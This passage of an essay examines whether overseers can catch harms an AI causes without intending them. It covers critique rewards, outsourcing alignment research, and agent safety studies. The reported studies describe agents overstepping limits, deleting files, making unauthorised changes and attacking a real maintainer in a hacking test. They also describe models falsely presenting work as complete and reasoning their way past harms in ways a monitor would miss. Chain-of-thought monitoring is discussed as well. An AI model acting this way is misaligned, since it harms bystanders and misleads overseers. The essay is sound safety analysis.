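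Another approach is to train the AI to care about people in general, so that it looks for harms without being prompted. Wentworth gave this suggestion about a 10% chance. Its proponent thought that human values aren't very complicated for a system that already has the right concepts, and that language models are good at learning human concepts. Wentworth was less dismissive than he might have been, because his own research is about why different minds might arrive at the same concepts. This is also the only one of these fixes that doesn't depend on the overseer, although an AI that cares about people can still overlook harms.

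### Rewarding critiques

A user called William_S began with an awkward question for Wentworth's side: if people can't get an AI to tell them whether they will be happy with a plan, why can they get it to design a fusion generator that works, rather than one that only looks to them as if it works? Kumar answered that it is easy to measure whether something works. Developers can build the generator and measure its power output, but they have no similar way to measure whether people will be happy with the outcome.

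William_S accepted the difference but thought people could get feedback on a related task, writing critiques. In a critique, an AI explains to the judge of a proposed action what is wrong with that action. The AI receives a reward of 1 if the judge is unhappy with the expected outcome after reading the critique, and 0 otherwise. Its average reward for a given critique is therefore the probability that the critique leaves the judge unhappy.

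In the fusion example, with invented numbers, a complaint that the generator hums might turn the judge against the design 5% of the time. An explanation of how to convert the generator into a warhead, with enough detail for a physicist to confirm, might do so 90% of the time. Training for the reward therefore strongly favours the warhead critique, even though nobody has mentioned weapons. This addresses the problem of not knowing what to ask, because the critic is rewarded for finding whatever would upset the judge most. It also produces the thoughts about bombs that were missing before, so an overseer who reads the critic's reasoning will find them.

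Now suppose the next design is harmless. The critic gets no reward for admitting this, so it may claim, in technical language the judge can't follow, that the magnets will slowly poison the groundwater. She rejects the design. If one design in ten is dangerous, and critiques lead her to reject 90% of the dangerous designs and 90% of the harmless ones, then her rejections are uninformative, because a rejected design still has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If she can check claims well enough that critiques lead her to reject only 30% of the harmless designs, that chance rises to 25%, and if she rejects only 5% of them, it rises to about two thirds. So the scheme depends on how hard it is to make a false objection persuasive.

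William_S recognized this, saying that the reward alone would not be enough and that researchers would also need recursive evaluation, in which AIs help to judge other AIs' judgements, or debate, in which AIs argue opposing sides before a judge. He called the result a "hard but potentially tractable problem". The approach could fail if people learn to ignore correct warnings because the AI can make any plan sound bad, or if the consequences are too complicated to explain in a critique that earns the reward.

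Those failures are narrower than the one Wentworth described. The critique scheme would probably work for the fusion design, since a physicist can confirm a claim about warheads that she hadn't thought of herself. But when no person can follow a plan, the judge has to rely on what the critics say about it. The weak part of the scheme is then the judge, who is the main subject of Wentworth's later writing.

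### The ignorant client

In March 2023 Wentworth considered the hope that AI could do alignment research itself. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* opens with a comic video in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that nobody can do this, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

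Wentworth expected people who delegate alignment to an AI to be like a client who hires an expert in a field he doesn't understand. His main claim was that the client's ignorance limits what he can delegate, however good the expert is. An ignorant client can't tell an expert from a confident fraud, so he can't hire well, and for the same reason a person who rates an AI's answers can't reliably reward expert thinking. Worse, the client doesn't find out that he has failed, so he can't improve by trial and error.

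Wentworth returned to the GPT-3 example and admitted that at least 30% of the people hoping to outsource alignment would spot that particular mistake, but he expected the real ones to be subtler. He saw some value in better interfaces, and described an aircraft whose pilots kept retracting the landing gear when they meant to move the flaps, because the two levers were identical and side by side. Adding a small rubber wheel to one lever solved the problem. But whoever designs such an interface has to know which mistakes to expect.

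Wentworth's preferred remedy was for the client to learn something about the subject. The 2022 post had offered no remedy, but this one can succeed to varying degrees. A boss who had thought about failures other than deception would be somewhat more likely to question the GPT-3 answer, and he thought even partial understanding was very valuable.

A reviewer on the forum found these points relevant but uncharitable to the people he was criticising. Their hope depends on checking being easier than producing, so that people can understand ideas they could never have come up with. The reviewer argued that if this were mostly false, someone who solved alignment would be no better at convincing others than someone with a wrong solution, and the world doesn't look like that. But the reviewer worried that a reckless laboratory would consult its AI about safety and then carry out whatever reckless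 plan the AI suggested. Outsourcing might be of some use to people who moved one step at a time and had strong safeguards against deception, but nobody yet knew how to build those safeguards.

Wentworth rejected the principle in June 2024, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a post on his disagreement with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He argued that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, such as the refrigerator or the desk chair, he would usually find flaws he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid, and that manufacturers have no reason to fix flaws buyers don't notice. He thought there was roughly zero chance that checking is generally easy, as Christiano believed, but still a real chance that people would successfully outsource most alignment work.

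One commenter had the opposite experience with household goods. When researching a popular product, they mostly found clever features they would never have thought of. A refrigerator also doesn't have to be the best possible one to be worth having.

Neither side's examples quite fit the harm in the 2022 post. Checking is easy when the checker knows what would count as a failure, as with a sum or a generator's power output. An overlooked side effect isn't on the checker's list of failures, so it is about the worst case for the reviewer's principle. But Wentworth's refrigerator is only worse than it could be, while the harm in the post is mass death. That is a much less subtle failure than a badly designed shelf, and an overseer can put it on her list today.

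### Wentworth's later views

By 2025 Wentworth was applying the idea to research produced by AI. *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, a post from that February, reports his view that the median path to doom runs through AI "slop", work that looks good but isn't, rather than through AIs that scheme against people. As in the 2022 post, the disaster requires no hostile thought, but here the overseer misses a flaw in the safety research itself.

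*Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* raises the same worry in order to answer it. Recognising good alignment research is easier than producing it, but perhaps only slightly. When Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in 2021 how suddenly advanced AI would arrive, onlookers were confused about who was right. An AI might likewise make reasonable points that nobody could assess. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that some types of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others. This seems a better starting point than a general rule about checking. It also applies to side effects, since some are much easier to confirm than others once an AI has pointed them out.

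Wentworth's position has changed little since then. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* he accepts that people will need to outsource some work to AI if little time remains, but he expects human understanding to remain the main bottleneck, partly because somebody has to tell slop from progress. He intends to keep working on foundations until very late.

His plan uses interpretability to understand an AI's internal concepts well enough to find a good goal among them, rather than to watch for bad thoughts. He then wants to redirect the AI's search for plans toward that goal. If this worked, the AI would be planning for human welfare, so it would have its own reason to consider who might die. Commenters on the update doubted that a mind's values are stored in one place where they could be replaced. One guessed that giving an existing mind precise new values would be about as hard as writing a new mind.

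## What tests of AI agents show about overlooked harm

Wentworth and his critics argued about hypothetical AIs, but since 2025 researchers have been able to test parts of the dispute on AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks by operating a computer or other software. Most agents write out their reasoning as they work, so a reader can often tell whether an agent considered a harm before causing it. Studies of models that conceal their reasoning don't test Wentworth's argument, because it assumes the overseer can see every thought the AI has.

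### Agents that do not stop to consider

In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 90 tasks on a simulated desktop computer with files, email and a browser. In a third of the tasks, a harmless instruction leads the agent to harmful material. In another third, the user leaves out something important. The rest have contradictory or impossible goals. One user asks the agent to copy a text file into a comment on someone's post, and the file contains a death threat. Another asks it to run the script that tidies a folder. The folder holds two scripts, and agents often pick one by its name and run it without reading it first, deleting all the files.

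An AI judge read each agent's reasoning and actions. On average, the agents set out to do the undesirable thing in 80.8% of tasks and did it in 41.3%. Claude Opus 4 set out to do it least often, in 63.3% of tasks, and DeepSeek-R1 most often, in 95.5%.

These rates also count harm that the agents noticed. When Shayegani and colleagues read the transcripts, they found some agents that thought only about how to do the task and never about whether to do it. GPT-4.1 quoted the death threat in its reasoning and then worked out where to click to copy it. Other agents saw the problem and carried on. One wrote that giving every user access to a folder of confidential files was insecure, recommended a safer setting, and typed the insecure one anyway. The paper counts both kinds toward the 80.8% and doesn't give a breakdown. The researchers also refined the tasks in trial runs until they reliably brought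 out the behaviour, so the figure is a poor guide to how often ordinary work goes wrong.

Still, the GPT-4.1 transcript shows an agent about to cause harm with no thought of hurting anybody. It would not have fooled an overseer, since the threat is in the text and she only needs to react to it. The script is closer to Wentworth's scenario. An agent that hasn't opened the script has no thoughts about deletion for an overseer to read, so she would have to open it herself. That would take her a minute, whereas Wentworth's overseer faces a plan she can't follow.

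The researchers then added general reminders to the agents' instructions. One version told them to consider safety, privacy, feasibility and ethics, and another also told them to pause and reflect before every step. Neither named the particular harm in a task. With the second version, Claude Opus 4's rate fell from 63.3% to 21.1% and GPT-4.1's from 84.4% to 44.4%. Most other models improved less, and one small model got slightly worse. For many of these harms, a general reminder was enough, without the specific questions that Wentworth had argued overseers won't think to ask. The reminders also produced more cases in which agents described the danger and went ahead anyway.

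Later tests make the hazard harder to spot. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), every instruction is harmless and the harm becomes apparent only during the work. In *SEAM* (2026), which covers subjects such as allergies, medication and pregnancy, an agent can recognise the hazard only by combining two facts that are harmless separately. An invented example would be a guest's allergy on one screen and the dinner order on another. According to *SEAM*'s full title, agents know the harm and commit it anyway. In Gao's terms, this is harm foreseen but ignored, and an overseer with full access could find it in the agent's thoughts.

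*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures side effects more directly. Eleven leading models worked through 201 office tasks, and a program found that they had changed something without the user's authorisation in 15.2% of runs. The rate was still 12.8% among runs that achieved what the user wanted, and an overseer who checked only the requested result would have approved those runs. Unauthorised changes were most common when requests were ambiguous, but they still averaged 8.4% for clear requests with a trap built into the task. The program checks actions against permissions, so it can't make the distinction that Wentworth's argument depends on, between an agent that never noticed the extra change and one that noticed and didn't mind.

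In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt described a different kind of unplanned misbehaviour in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. On large tasks that are hard to check, the models skipped the trickier parts and then presented the work as complete. Greenblatt suspected that habits from training caused this, helped by motivated reasoning, and that the model wasn't "actively and saliently optimizing for" it. If so, an overseer who searched the model's thoughts for a plan to deceive the user would find none, even though the user was deceived.

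Greenblatt drew mostly on personal experience with two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, on unusually difficult work, and offered the explanation as speculation. The harm was also just bad work and didn't affect bystanders. But the experience is relevant to Shlegeris's proposal to question the AI, because when Greenblatt asked a model whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. It was unclear whether the model had this in mind before it was asked.

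### Asking a model about its own attack

A more serious test of questioning followed an incident in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was measuring the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model was supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it attacked a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise. The attack caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

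Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, investigated why Mythos 5 had written that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. They rebuilt the situation in a simulation with no internet access. During a long job, an agent periodically summarises its progress in notes and continues from those. The researchers took the notes from just before a key step and made as many as 16 edits to indicate that the maintainer was a real outsider. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

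The edits improved Mythos 5's answers, and after about four of them it said more often than not that attacking would be harmful and out of bounds. But its behaviour did not change, and with all 16 edits in place it continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting preparations as well as attempts. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 runs.

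Learning who would be hurt made no measurable difference. A prohibition made a large difference, which is somewhat reassuring, but somebody has to think of a harm before they can prohibit it.

Among replays in which a model attacked, the share containing explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems ranged from 11% to 57%, depending on the model. In 100 other scenarios that Järviniemi and colleagues built, the share ranged from 40% for Mythos 5 to 99% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The 99% figure is hard to interpret because GPT-6 Astra also wrote in 89% of all its runs that its tool results were fabricated.

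Runs that contain such reasoning mostly fit Gao's case of harm foreseen but ignored. Runs without it may be negligence, since a model that gives the right answer when asked could have worked it out during the run. The model might also have foreseen the harm without writing that down. A chain of thought omits some of what a model computes, so these figures can't be used to tell how many runs belong in each group.

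The attack isn't quite Wentworth's scenario in either case, because Mythos 5 thought a great deal about the maintainer, whose project it needed to reach its goal. Those thoughts, like the mammoth hunter's, would have given an overseer reason to step in. The model overlooked or dismissed the fact that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, which the overseer could have checked.

The experiment counts more against Shlegeris's expectation that a capable model's wrong answers would be deliberate lies. With few edits in the notes, Mythos 5 often answered wrongly and gave bad reasons. It took the maintainer's public mention of AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was a planted character. It also argued that the exercise had to be solvable and so the maintainer had to be part of it, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. A preliminary look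 at its chain of thought found similar errors.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one favoured the conclusion that let the model continue. An AI that considers a harm and then persuades itself to dismiss it doesn't clearly fit any of Gao's three cases. Such an AI can mislead an overseer without lying to her. Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed a similar incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

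Asking repeatedly, as Shlegeris had suggested, might not have helped either. The further Mythos 5 got into the attack, the more often it said the maintainer was fictional, even with all 16 edits in place. When the researchers told it to investigate first, it never concluded that the maintainer was real. Other models usually did. But the investigation was itself a simulation, so it isn't clear what a careful investigator should have concluded.

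Other models besides Mythos 5 also showed a gap between their answers and their behaviour. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that this would harm real people. The result depended on the wording of the question, and when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap. All these tests were hacking exercises, in which the model's task is to attack, and the researchers don't claim that the results extend to other work.

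An overseer who can stop the run needs only a truthful answer from the agent, regardless of what the agent would have done with the same knowledge. The models other than Mythos 5 mostly answered truthfully.

### Stepping in before a mistake

An overseer who gets no help from the agent has to predict its mistake herself. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measured how well AI supervisors do this. Small AI models worked in the back office of a simulated online shop, on jobs where one overlooked fact changes the right action. For example, a model calculating compensation for late deliveries might miss a dull-looking memo that moved the promised dates because of a strike.

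The supervisor watched a recorded run and saw each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, before it took effect. It could replace one action in the run, and nobody told it whether the run would fail. The researchers then restored the shop to that moment and had the same worker continue five times from the supervisor's action and five times from the original action. If the worker succeeded in three of the five continuations from the supervisor's action and none from the original, the supervisor earned 60 points.

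Five supervisors each watched 62 runs heading for failure and 25 heading for success.

| Supervisor | Intervened in failing runs | Average gain in those runs, in points | Intervened in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 | 8 of 25 |
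| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 | 3 of 25 |

The supervisors were very good at identifying bad runs but much less good at saving them. Identifying them matters more for Wentworth's problem, because an overseer can prevent a catastrophe by halting the project without knowing how to complete it safely. Most of the successful runs came from a stronger worker that produced none of the failures, so the supervisors might have been recognising that worker's style. Canale and Soulis tested this with extra successful runs by the weaker workers and found no sign that they were.

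But a model can pick out a bad run without foreseeing the mistake. GPT-6.1 Sol tended to step in early, and 81% of its interventions in failing runs made the worker read something rather than redo the pending action. Those interventions could reflect a general suspicion of careless work as much as a prediction. It was among the best at diagnosing these failures afterwards, scoring 45.2 points when it knew the run had failed and could see all of it, compared with 30.6 live. None of the three other models tested both ways showed a significant gap.

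These supervisors also had an easier job than Wentworth's overseer. The workers were deliberately small models, and one of the two best supervisors, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had also served as a worker. The supervisors knew what the task was, and only failures to do it correctly counted, so a side effect on somebody outside the shop would not have counted.

William_S's proposal to reward critiques would need AI critics that find problems nobody has told them to look for. Greenblatt found that AI reviewers were reasonably good on straightforward work but much more likely to miss cheating when their instructions didn't name the type of cheating. Even when the instructions did name it, a persuasive write-up occasionally convinced them. These results are a discouraging sign for the proposal, though the reviewers were general-purpose models without the training William_S had in mind.

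### What hard tasks force a model to write down

An argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) suggests that overseers will be able to read a dangerous plan even without Wentworth's perfect access. A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all leading models, produces text one small piece at a time. For each piece, information passes upward through a fixed number of layers. Results from the upper layers can get back to the lower ones only if the model writes something down and reads it back as input. A long enough series of steps, each depending on the one before, therefore has to pass through the written text.

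Korbak and colleagues conclude from this that models must use their chain of thought as working memory on hard enough tasks. They expect people to be able to read it by default, because models learn from human language. If the worst harms require long reasoning, at least part of that reasoning should be visible. Their main examples are an AI copying itself to outside computers and an AI sabotaging its developers' work. Both take planning and have to escape notice. Shlegeris and Shah co-wrote the paper, and its examples fit what both argued in 2022 about an AI that has to get around people.

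The argument covers only what the AI must work out to finish its task. Designing a fusion generator takes long calculations, so a good deal of the physics would have to appear in the text. But GPT-N can finish the design without reasoning about bombs. A harder project requires the AI to write more about the project, but not about its side effects. A clean chain of thought therefore doesn't rule out harm that the AI can cause without reasoning about it.

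Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that some dangerous tasks may not need much reasoning, and they leave open whether the most serious harms do. They also warn that models with a different design could reason at length internally without writing it down.

Their argument is still useful to Wentworth's overseer because it means that a complicated plan should leave a written record. She could read the plan and try to predict its effects, or give it to another AI to examine.

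### Agents far more capable than their overseers

Greater ability should reduce some of these failures. Opening a script before running it makes an agent better at its job, so developers have commercial reasons to train for such care. Greater ability does much less to stop an agent that sees the harm and proceeds anyway. In the 100 hacking scenarios, GPT-5.5 attempted the full attack in 0% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rate may have risen partly because more capable models can overcome the practical obstacles that GPT-5.5 mostly cited when it held back.

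Anthropic's newer models, by contrast, attempted the full attack less often. Mythos 5 attempted it in 60% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement would hold outside a test.

None of these experiments tests the seventh step of Wentworth's argument, where the plan is too complicated for the overseer to predict. Researchers can score a harm only if they recognise it, so every harm in these tests is one that people understood by the time they read the transcript. ReplayRCA's supervisors were also about as capable as the agents they watched, or more so. A closer test would pair a weak overseer with a much stronger agent, on projects whose side effects only the experimenters know in advance, though it would still be limited to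 harms that some person can foresee.
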